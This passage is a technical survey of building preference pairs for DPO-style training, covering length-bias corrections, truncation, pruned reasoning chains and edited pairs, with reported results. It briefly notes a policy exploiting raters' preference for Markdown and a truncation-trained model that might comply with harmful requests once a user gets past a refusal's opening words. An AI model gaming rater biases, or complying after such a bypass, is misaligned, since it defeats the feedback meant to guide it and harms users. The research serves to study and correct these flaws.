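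Experiments by Park, Chen, Lu, Ferrara and their colleagues test length penalties and modified losses. They don't test limiting length ratios or matching lengths, so the argument for those methods depends on the reasoning above. For developers who already score many samples per prompt, a tuned length penalty has the best direct evidence.

### Correcting for length in the loss

Developers who can't rebuild their pairs can change the loss. Park and colleagues' version, known as R-DPO, assumes that the policy should maximize the reward minus $\alpha$ for every token it writes. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this assumption gives

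$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The plus sign works as a penalty because it raises the predicted preference for a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one. Length then explains part of the label, so the policy learns less from the pair. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 1, and the prediction starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the prediction starts at 0.27, and the pair has almost three times as much influence as in the first case.

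Park and colleagues compared R-DPO models with ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of the same average length. The R-DPO models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and the method penalizes every additional token equally.

Lu and colleagues' loss, SamPO, corrects the arithmetic instead. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, it draws 200 of the longer response's token log-ratios at random and adds up only those. The labels don't change, so any preference for length among the judges remains. Their Tülu 2 model's answers still grew longer in training, from an average of 262 tokens to 339 with SamPO, compared with 372 with DPO. SamPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, 17.6% against 15.0%. On the Reddit summaries, a smaller model averaged 70 tokens with SamPO and 54 with DPO.

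Both methods had problems when Ferrara and colleagues tried them on MultiPref in 2026. They also tested their own method, BA-DPO, which applies when one response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other. It adds a learned number $\theta$ to the margin if the longer response was chosen and subtracts it if the longer response was rejected. $\theta$ represents the raters' shared preference for length. The developer trains it together with the policy and discards it afterwards, so there is less pressure on the policy itself to learn that preference.

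The table gives results for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The held-out gap is the trained reward's accuracy on pairs whose responses clearly differ in length minus its accuracy on the other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the reward uses length to predict the labels.

| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
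| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

Answers were longer after SamPO than after plain DPO, most clearly in the smaller model. R-DPO removed most of the added length, but its gap turned negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO overcorrected, favoring the shorter response when lengths differed.

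The negative gap is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. When length sways the raters, a model that ignores length should predict their labels less well on unequal pairs, so its gap would be somewhat below zero. In another of their experiments, they simulated raters who favored certain groups of names in signatures, then corrected a trained policy until it used the groups about equally. This unbiased policy still had a gap of −0.05.

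A heavier length penalty clearly overshot. At $\alpha=0.02$, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before training. Markdown formatting, which the raters also liked, appeared in 70% of those answers, compared with 62% under DPO. Correcting for length left the raters' other preferences in the labels, and the policy seems to have exploited the preference for Markdown instead.

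### When the longer answer really is better

A longer answer may win because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, so a correction that removes all preference for length could also remove some quality.

The labels alone can't show how much of the preference for long responses is justified. In MultiPref, long responses might deserve 1 extra point of reward and the raters might be fair, or long responses might deserve nothing extra and every rater might add 1 point for length. Both explanations predict exactly the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds for any way of dividing the preference between quality and bias. BA-DPO avoids the problem by starting from the reference model and letting $\theta$ account for most of the preference, which is a choice about what counts as bias.

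A study therefore has to hold either quality or length fixed while the other varies. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, did both with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times, which made it longer but added no information, lost to the original more often than it won. When they asked for more detail, the resulting longer answers won more often. The judge's choices apparently depend more on the amount of information in an answer than on its number of words.

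That doesn't mean the information is useful. In one of their examples, the question is whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred several hundred words about context and potential harm, while a human preferred a much shorter answer.

Hu and colleagues then changed AlpacaEval so that the judge compares each response with a baseline answer of similar length. They tested Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO. DPO still improved the models at matched lengths, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark, so part of its apparent gain came from length. Matching lengths is a little too strict, because a model gets no credit for writing more when the question requires it.

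Questions with checkable answers provide a better test, because a developer can see without a judge whether the longer responses are right more often. For open-ended requests, Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of labels from raters known to be free of the bias toward length. These labels would show how much of the preference for longer responses is due to quality.

### Choosing the shorter response on purpose

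Models that reason at length before answering often use thousands of tokens on easy questions. To correct this, developers can build pairs in which the chosen response is deliberately short. These pairs are meant to teach brevity, so developers need to control for correctness instead of length.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. They kept only the problems for which all 16 solutions were correct, and marked the shortest as chosen and the longest as rejected. Training needed about 800 examples and 50 steps.

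Their loss, LCPO, replaces the implicit reward with

$$\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)},\qquad \bar p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $\bar p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Since this is an average, a long rejected response has no more pull than a short one.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model used 54% fewer tokens on average and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 57% fewer. The smaller model's accuracy hardly changed. The larger model gained 1.1 points on grade-school problems but lost 0.8 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 2.7 on the much harder AIME24. The loss on AIME24 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems, so it could be chance. But shortening the answers may also have reduced accuracy. Hong and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had already mastered, hoping it would keep exploring on hard ones,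 yet its answers to AIME24 also became 49% shorter.

Training on easier problems shortens a model's answers more. Training on problems that the model always solved cut its answers to MATH-500 from 4,223 tokens to 2,033, compared with 2,468 for problems it sometimes solved and 3,130 for problems it never solved. The shortest solutions to harder problems are still long, so the model learns less brevity from them. Accuracy stayed at about 92% even when every chosen solution was wrong, so the model seems to have learned about length from the pairs and very little about correctness.

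Ordinary DPO can make a model less accurate when the pairs favor shorter solutions. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen response was the shortest correct solution. The rejected response was either a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long or a longer incorrect one. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME24 and from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500. DPO had lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, which is known as likelihood displacement.

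Pan, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two texts, since making the rejected text less likely also affects wording it shares with the chosen one. The sum over tokens probably contributes, because the longer rejected response has more tokens whose probability can be lowered. Adding a term that directly rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability raised accuracy to 55.8% and 92.8% on the same pairs and shortened the answers further.

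Hong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about plain DPO. On their pairs, it kept accuracy at 92.0% on MATH-500 while cutting length by a third, and they argue that a likelihood term interferes with learning a length preference. The disagreement may come from the amount of training. Hong and colleagues trained for fifty steps on a few hundred pairs, which may be too little for displacement to do much harm, whereas Pan, Yu and colleagues drew their pairs from almost 10,000 problems. For a larger dataset, including the likelihood term seems safer.

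Their experiment also shows that a model can learn to write shorter responses without doing less work. After plain DPO, the model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME24 but took 306 steps on average instead of 253. It wrote clipped sentences but repeated just as much work. Among the sampled solutions, only 34% of those with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps.

ChainPrune therefore selects for both. It merges equivalent steps from 16 sampled solutions into a tree, so it can join the start of one solution to a more direct ending from another. The chosen response is a correct path with few steps and few tokens. A rejected response is either correct but much longer in both steps and tokens, or incorrect and longer. With the likelihood term included, the models used 28.1% fewer tokens and 26.8% fewer steps on average, and their accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. The savings are smaller than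 LCPO's, but some of ChainPrune's rejected solutions are wrong, so a model can learn correctness as well as brevity from its pairs.

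## Cutting responses short before training

A developer who can't find two good samples of equal length can cut the end off the longer one to match the shorter. Developers can also keep a fixed share of each response, such as the first 40%. Responses also lose their endings by accident, when the model reaches its output limit before finishing or the training program trims a text that is too long.

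Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 250. Both counts include the end token, which a model produces to stop writing.

| | Chosen | Rejected | End tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 400 | 250 | Both |
| First 40% of each | 160 | 100 | Neither |
| Both cut to the shorter length | 250 | 250 | Rejected only |

If the developer cuts the same share from both responses, the chosen one is still 1.6 times as long as the rejected one, so length can still predict the label. Cutting both to the length of the shorter one removes that difference. With either method, the developer has to assume that the label given to the full responses also applies to their beginnings.

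### Keeping a fixed share of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, proposed that the qualities that determine a preference label mostly appear early in a response. To test this, they cut the responses in three public datasets to various fractions of their length and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on each version. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench after training on versions of one dataset, Skywork.

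| RewardBench category | Complete | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Difficult chat | 70.4 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Reasoning | 70.4 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
| Overall | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |

The overall score at 40% is slightly better than with complete responses, but only because an 11-point gain in reasoning offset a 10-point loss in chat. Truncating at this level would make a reward model for a chat assistant considerably worse.

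The other datasets show different patterns. When UltraFeedback responses were cut to 40% of their length, chat accuracy rose slightly, from 79.5% to 80.7%, while reasoning accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.8%. When responses in a dataset from the RLHFlow project were cut to half their length, reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Qi and colleagues don't explain these changes. Some may be due to chance, but finding out would take repeated training runs.

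In another experiment, they trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with complete responses, 87% with the first 40% of each response and 70.5% with the first tenth. Quality seems to be visible almost at once, although a reward model could get some of this accuracy from length, because a tenth of a long response is longer than a tenth of a short one (40 tokens against 25 in the example above).

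The results for DPO are less striking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% before training on Skywork, 24.9% after training on complete responses and 25.2% after training on the first half of each response. Training on the first 40% also gave 24.9%, but training on the first 25% gave 21.1%, which was no improvement over the untrained model. Training on complete responses added only about 3.5 points, and each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss from truncation.

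The early signal isn't limited to text from language models. Models write from left to right, which might have explained the signal, so Qi and colleagues repeated the reward-model experiment on SHP, a dataset of responses that people wrote and judged. Overall accuracy was 70.1% with complete responses, 69.9% with the first 40% of each response and 67.1% with the first 25%.

They also compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with its reference model, token by token. The two differed most at the start of a response and became more alike as it went on. Qi and colleagues take this as a warning about preference training in general, and they don't recommend truncation as a remedy. They caution that training on beginnings produces shallow alignment, which improves benchmark scores but may take the model further from what people value. A model could learn to start its responses well and then continue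 much as it did before training.

In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested fixed-share truncation, but to save computation. They trained Qwen3-4B on human-labelled pairs with a version of DPO that averages the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them. Keeping the first 75% of each response barely changed average accuracy on seven benchmarks (58.3% to 58.1%), but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 50.1% to 43.3%.

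In another run, the model processed the complete responses but the loss included only a random 60% of their tokens. The Arena-Hard win rate fell to 44.9%, almost as far as it did with truncated responses, so the missing endings may not have caused the drop. Each result comes from one training run. Keeping 75% of each response brought modest savings, lowering peak memory by 11% and the time per training step by about 2%.

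Wu and colleagues also cut responses at random points and show that this favours early tokens, because every cut keeps the beginning but only some keep the end. If the share kept varies evenly between 50% and 100%, a token in the first half of a response gets on average 1.39 times its usual weight in their loss, while a token nine tenths of the way through gets 0.21 times.

### Cutting both responses to the shorter length

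*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces equal-length truncation under the name POET. The method is motivated by a mismatch between training and generation. The DPO loss gives every token the same weight, but during generation each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

Their theorem concerns the ideal policy that DPO aims for. Let $R_k(y)$ be the reward that the first $k$ tokens of a response have earned. Let $V_k(y)$ be the value of what follows the cut, meaning the reward that an ideal policy could still expect from there, less the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose that labels compare the sums of the two:

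$$P(y_{w,\le k}\succ y_{l,\le k})=\sigma\big(R_k(y_w)+V_k(y_w)-R_k(y_l)-V_k(y_l)\big)$$

For the ideal policy, each sum equals the implicit reward of the first $k$ tokens plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels, as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO, leaving the DPO formula applied to the two beginnings. Training on beginnings with such labels therefore leads to the same ideal policy as training on complete responses.

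Real labels, however, take account of how the responses actually end, so they can favour the response with the worse beginning. Suppose one beginning has earned 2 points and an ideal policy could expect 1 more, which makes the beginning worth 3. The actual response goes wrong and loses 1 point, so it earns only 1 in total. If the other response has a beginning worth 2 and earns 2 in total, the label favours that response.

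Xiao, Chen and colleagues can't compute $V_k$, so they assume that it hardly differs between the two responses and reuse the original labels. To support this assumption, they cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete them, and scored the results with ArmoRM. On average, completions of the preferred response scored higher even when the cut came early, and their lead grew more and more slowly as the models received more of each response. But in many individual pairs, the ending could still determine which response is better.

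A second check tests whether individual pairs keep their ranking after the cut. A model completes the cut response, and ArmoRM compares the result with the shorter response, which the cut leaves whole. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of UltraFeedback pairs, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in two datasets of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own samples. ArmoRM had also labelled the dataset that scored 98.5%, so that result isn't an independent test of the labels.

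### What equal length achieved

The table shows the change when Xiao, Chen and colleagues added equal-length truncation to ordinary DPO. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so the win rates aren't comparable with those judged by GPT-4.

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, Arena-Hard | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 12.9 → 24.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 | −11% |
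| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 16.9 → 28.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 | −15% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9 → 70.4 | 36.3 → 29.1 | −19% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 78.4 → 79.7 | 61.2 → 61.7 | −13% |

The two models without earlier preference training gained the most. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7 points on Arena-Hard, and its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval also fell, from 63.3% to 58.2%. Xiao, Chen and colleagues attribute such drops in ordinary win rate to judges' preference for long answers. This preference may be part of the reason, but Gemma's answers also became shorter without any loss on Arena-Hard.

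To separate the effects of equal length and shorter length, they trained the Mistral model on responses cut in two ways. One version kept a share of each response's original length. The other first made the two responses in each pair equal in length, then kept the same share of both. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, share of original length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
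| DPO, share of equal length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO, share of original length | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO, share of equal length | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

With DPO, cutting responses to a fixed share of their length raised the score by at most 4.3 points, while cutting the two responses in each pair to equal length raised it by 11.8. Cutting both further, to a quarter of that equal length, still gave a better model than any fixed-share cut. With SimPO, every fixed-share cut made the model worse.

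Most of the gain from truncation with DPO seems to come from equalizing token counts rather than from focusing on early tokens. Equal lengths correct the sum over tokens that drives length exploitation. On the same Mistral model, SamPO, which equalizes token counts without favouring beginnings, reached 22.4%, while D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight without equalizing lengths, reached only 15.1%.

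SimPO already divides the sum over tokens by length, so the sum isn't a problem, and SamPO didn't improve it (19.6% against 20.0%). Equal-length truncation still raised SimPO's win rate by 4.2 points with Mistral and 5.8 with Llama-3-8B. Truncation must therefore help in some way other than correcting for length in the sum, perhaps by emphasizing the beginnings of responses.

The largest gain came in safety training, where the chosen response was the safer of the two. On 500 harmful requests, the share of safe answers from the Mistral model rose from 45.2% with DPO to 82.1% with truncation added. A refusal usually appears in the first sentence, so cutting the rest loses little. But Qi and colleagues' warning applies most directly here. A model that has learned only how to begin a refusal may comply once a user gets it past the opening words, and testing the model with plain harmful requests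 wouldn't reveal that.

### When the ending decides

Suppose the preferred response is a correct 250-token proof and the rejected response is a 400-token proof whose only error is at token 320. Cutting both to 250 tokens removes the error, but the longer proof is still labeled as rejected, so the model learns to avoid 250 tokens of sound reasoning.

If two responses start with the same tokens, cutting both before they first differ leaves them identical, so the pair provides no training signal. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to write structured records, points out that DPO's gradients cancel exactly over the tokens before the first difference.

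Cutting responses short is risky for mathematics because the final answer often decides the label. Xiao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but say developers rarely use DPO and similar methods for such tasks. That is hard to accept now, because Hong, Lee, Pan and their colleagues all trained models on pairs of mathematical solutions. Cutting those solutions short would have removed many of the final answers.

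Their own results show that the method can also hurt performance on data where the risk is less obvious. With SimPO and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, equal-length truncation lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points on the dataset where 93.8% of rankings stayed the same after truncation. It raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points on the datasets where 98.5% and 98.9% stayed the same. These figures don't establish a threshold, because the Mistral model gained 11.8 points with DPO on UltraFeedback, where only 91.4% of rankings stayed the same. The datasets also differ in how far apart the two responses are in quality, so a high percentage is a good sign but doesn't guarantee that truncation will help. In a 2026 summary of their work, Xiao, Chen and colleagues describe the method as a targeted correction that doesn't suit every dataset.

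Developers can instead base the labels on the beginnings themselves. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) pairs equally long beginnings of different solutions, has models continue from each, and labels the beginning that helps them more as preferred. The label doesn't depend on whether the original solution was correct. This removes the mismatch between text and label but requires generating and checking many continuations.

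### What happens to the end token

A complete response also teaches a model where to stop, because DPO changes the probability of the end token along with the rest of the text. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking the actions of phone-operating agents, states that its DPO sum includes the end token. Qi and colleagues and Xiao, Chen and colleagues don't discuss the end token, although both methods affect it.

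Keeping only a fixed share of each response removes the end token from both. Preference training then doesn't directly teach the model when to stop, so it has to rely on what it learned in supervised fine-tuning.

Equal-length truncation keeps the end token only in the shorter response. In the example at the start, that is the rejected response, so training makes the model less likely to stop there. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs, the rejected response has the end token in those pairs, and training slightly encourages the model to keep writing. The published results show no consistent effect of this kind. Answers became shorter with DPO but about 10% longer with SimPO on the two models without earlier preference training. As a precaution, developers could remove the imbalance by cutting both responses one token earlier.

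A worse problem arises if the training software adds an end token to every response after cutting it. Both responses then seem to finish mid-sentence, and making the chosen one more likely can teach the model to stop mid-sentence too. Printing a few examples exactly as the model receives them will show whether this happens.

Responses must keep their endings if the pairs are meant to teach a model to finish sooner. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) builds such pairs from reasoning that runs longer than necessary. The chosen response is the shortest continuation that passes verification, and the rejected one is the original, longer continuation. If either exceeds the token limit, the method drops the pair instead of truncating it.

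Some faults appear only late in a response, so truncating both responses in a pair to the same length can remove them. For example, a model sometimes repeats one sentence until it reaches the output limit. If the chosen response has 250 tokens and the repetition in the rejected response starts at token 600, truncating both to 250 tokens removes the only fault that the pair could have taught the model to avoid.

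### Screening out accidental cut-offs

A response that stops at the output limit has no end token, and its last sentence usually breaks off. A judge will probably mark it down, even if everything up to that point is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, this penalizes the model for correct tokens generated before the limit. A method called DAPO avoids this by leaving unfinished responses out of the loss.

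The same thing can happen with preference pairs. If long, careful solutions reach the length limit more often than hasty ones, many of the rejected responses will be careful ones, and the model will learn to avoid careful work.

To build their pairs, Guo and colleagues sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs, sorted them by whether the final verdict was correct, and accepted only complete responses in the right format. They ended up with 559 pairs, using at most two rejected responses per input. Many inputs presumably produced no pair because all five verdicts agreed, so we can't tell from the number of pairs how many responses were cut off.

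The program that generates the responses normally records whether each one finished or ran out of tokens, and a developer can also check for a missing end token. Discarding every unfinished response tends to remove the hardest prompts, because they often need the longest answers. It is better to first generate those responses again with a higher limit. Any that still don't finish are more likely to be stuck, and the developer can use them as rejected responses to teach the model not to get stuck.

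Limits on input length can remove the difference between two responses even when both were complete. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a small classifier could predict people's choices from a language model's internal activations. The experiment used Anthropic's dialogues, in which the two texts of a pair differ only in the final reply. An earlier version kept the beginning of each conversation and cut the rest, which made 7.7% of the held-out pairs identical. The classifier could not tell the texts in these pairs apart, and its measured accuracy was four to five points too low.

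Kirin fixed this by keeping the last 384 tokens of each conversation instead of the first. That works when the replies are short, but it can remove the original request from a long conversation, so raising the limit or dropping the pair may be safer. Whichever fix they use, developers should count identical pairs after all trimming and tokenization, because those pairs may still differ in the original files.

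## Making pairs by editing one response into the other

Matching lengths or truncating makes two responses more alike, but separately written responses still differ in wording, order, tone and facts. Editing one response into the other avoids most of these differences, because the editor ideally changes only the part that should decide the label.

The editor can improve a response and mark the new version as chosen, or damage it and mark the new version as rejected. Suppose someone asks a model why the Moon has phases, and it answers: "The Moon reflects sunlight. As it orbits the Earth each month, we see more or less of its sunlit half. The Moon is full when it is between the Earth and the Sun." The last sentence is wrong because the Moon is new in that position.

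| Edit | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | The last sentence becomes "The Moon is full when the Earth is between it and the Sun." | Original answer |
| Damage | Original answer | "each month" becomes "each week" |

Improving a model's response corrects a mistake the model made, while damaging it adds one the editor thought of. If the editor adds a mistake the model never makes, such as confusing months with weeks, the model will learn little from the pair. The original mistake also remains in both responses, so the pair doesn't train the model to avoid it. But an editor can damage a response without knowing more than the model does, and can choose exactly which quality to remove.

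Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, used a language model both to improve rejected responses and to damage chosen ones. In their main method, GPT-4 changes only the undesirable parts of a rejected response, using the original chosen response as a guide, and the result becomes the new chosen response. Damaging the chosen response instead gave notably worse results. Jiang and colleagues think this task is harder for language models.

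They also changed the DPO loss, because a good edit alters few words and the many unchanged ones can dominate the loss. A token that differs between the two responses gets the weight $1+\min(1/p,\delta)$, where $p$ is its probability under the current policy and $\delta$ is a cap. Every other token has a weight of 1. A changed token with a probability of 0.25 therefore counts five times as much as an unchanged one, if $\delta$ is at least 4. In the rejected responses, the first token of a faulty passage usually had a low probability, and the tokens after it had much higher probabilities because they follow naturally from the first. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to the start of the mistake.

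### People and models as editors

Some preference pairs come from people who correct machine-written text as part of their job. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used machine translations that translators had corrected. The label preferring the corrected version is reliable because the translator wrote that version to improve on the original. Choosing between two finished translations is harder, since one may be more fluent and the other more faithful.

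They trained a multilingual model on these pairs with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. This raised the model's score on an automatic quality measure for English-to-Russian translation from 85.5 to 89.7. Supervised training on the corrected translations alone raised it to 95.3, and following that with a mixture of preference and supervised training raised it to 95.9.

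IPO alone did poorly in Russian partly because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Neither response in a pair had this fault, so comparing them couldn't teach the model to avoid it. The translators had also left 57% of the Russian translations unchanged, so the two responses in those pairs were identical and the model could learn nothing from them with IPO. In German, where the model could already translate well and only 6% of the pairs were identical, IPO alone did about as well as the best combination.

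A model can do the rewriting, guided by people's feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and say why. The model then rewrote these passages one at a time, from left to right. People took 455 seconds on average to mark up two answers and choose the better one, compared with 419 seconds just to choose.

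The 277 marked answers gave 1,303 single edits. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same model on different kinds of pairs and had people and a language model compare the results. The table summarizes the wins and losses as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Rating by people | Rating by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised, on fully rewritten answers | 1377 | 1353 |
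| Two samples, better one chosen by people | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit over original | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrite over original | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each edit over the previous version, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each edit over the previous version, all pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

This is the most direct comparison of edited and sampled pairs, and the edited pairs did better. However, the models trained on edited pairs had also gone through the supervised stage first and used a different loss. The supervised stage didn't help on its own, but the loss may have contributed to the better results.

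Smaller edits weren't clearly better than full rewrites. The two sets of 277 single edits gave quite different results. One set corrected only the first fault in each answer, while the other corrected faults from throughout the answers. Covering many kinds of faults may therefore matter more than keeping each edit small.

Automatic judges can also push a dataset towards larger edits. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a dataset of grammatical corrections that three language models judged. GPT-4o's corrections won 69.6% of their comparisons when it rewrote sentences freely, but 53.8% when it made minimal edits. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring edits will probably end up with many rewrites.

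### Contrastive revisions by a stronger model

Developers used revised answers in preference training before anyone tried to keep the revisions small. Anthropic had a model revise its answers to follow written principles, and Meta used human revisions for its Llama 3.1 models. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, think Meta's process was meant to widen the difference in quality between the two responses, not to limit their other differences. Their own method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), is meant to limit those other differences. The model in training answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

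D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs, using the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts for each. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser and judge. The table shows how similar the two responses in a pair were, measured by the share of all their distinct tokens that appear in both and by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. The last three columns give the gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero and APO-down are losses introduced alongside CLAIR. APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, while APO-down lowers both.

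| Chosen / rejected | Shared tokens | Characters to change | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision / Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| Better / worse of two Llama answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Better / worse of two UltraFeedback responses | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer / Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

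The first and last rows provide the best evidence for editing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, but with all three losses, revising Llama's answer worked far better than writing a new one. In supervised training on the chosen responses alone, the new answers did better, with a gain of 2.45 points compared to 0.65 for the revisions. With APO-zero, CLAIR closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo on this benchmark.

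The advantage over judged samples is less certain. Each gain in the table comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. On a second version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, the best gain was 5.95 with CLAIR and 5.35 with Llama's own samples. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the gain was larger with Llama's samples, at 7.6 points against 5.1 with CLAIR.

The revisions also weren't very small. They shared only slightly more tokens with the original than two independent Llama answers shared with each other. In one example, Llama counted two Paris restaurants in a table that contained three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number, but also dropped the closing question and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A reward trained on such a pair could learn to favor either the correction or the added remark.

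GPT-4 Turbo also wrote part of every chosen response but none of the rejected ones. Its text is off-policy for Llama, and the model can learn GPT-4 Turbo's habits along with its corrections, as can happen with any pairs labeled by author. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this by having the model in training make the edits itself, which works if it can follow the feedback.

The loss also mattered a great deal, since CLAIR gained 7.65 points with APO-zero and almost nothing with DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues also report that training on successive edits with DPO could make the model degenerate completely. One probable reason is likelihood displacement, in which training meant to favor the chosen response makes it less likely.

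### How one response pulls the other down

The original and improved Moon answers are identical up to "The Moon is full when". The log-ratios of this shared beginning cancel in the margin, so training on the pair doesn't directly change its probability.

After that, the chosen response continues "the Earth is between it and the Sun" and the rejected one "it is between the Earth and the Sun". Both end in "and the Sun", but after different text, so the log-ratios of these words can differ instead of cancelling. DPO makes "and the Sun" more likely after the correct wording and less likely after the wrong one. But the network represents the two contexts similarly, so lowering the probability in one tends to lower it in the other.

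*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) reports that DPO did worse than the paper's own method on edited summaries, and attributes this to DPO penalizing the whole rejected summary even though most of its words also appear in the edited one. The penalty cancels for the words before the first change, so the problem is with the shared words after it.

A little calculus shows when the chosen response falls. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so the log-probabilities change by approximately

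$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\varepsilon\,(\|g_w\|^2-g_w^{\top}g_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\varepsilon\,(g_w^{\top}g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The difference between the two changes is $\varepsilon\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step can't narrow the margin. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_w^{\top}g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

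Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2=100$, $g_w^{\top}g_l=110$ and $\|g_l\|^2=122$. The chosen response's log-probability then falls by $10\varepsilon$ and the rejected one's by $12\varepsilon$, so the margin grows by only $2\varepsilon$. If instead $g_w^{\top}g_l=90$ and $\|g_l\|^2=82$, the log-probabilities rise by $10\varepsilon$ and $8\varepsilon$. The log-probabilities of similar responses move together, and the response with the stronger gradient largely determines whether they rise or fall. Improbable tokens usually have stronger gradients, so adding an unlikely mistake to a good answer may be riskier than improving a typical answer.

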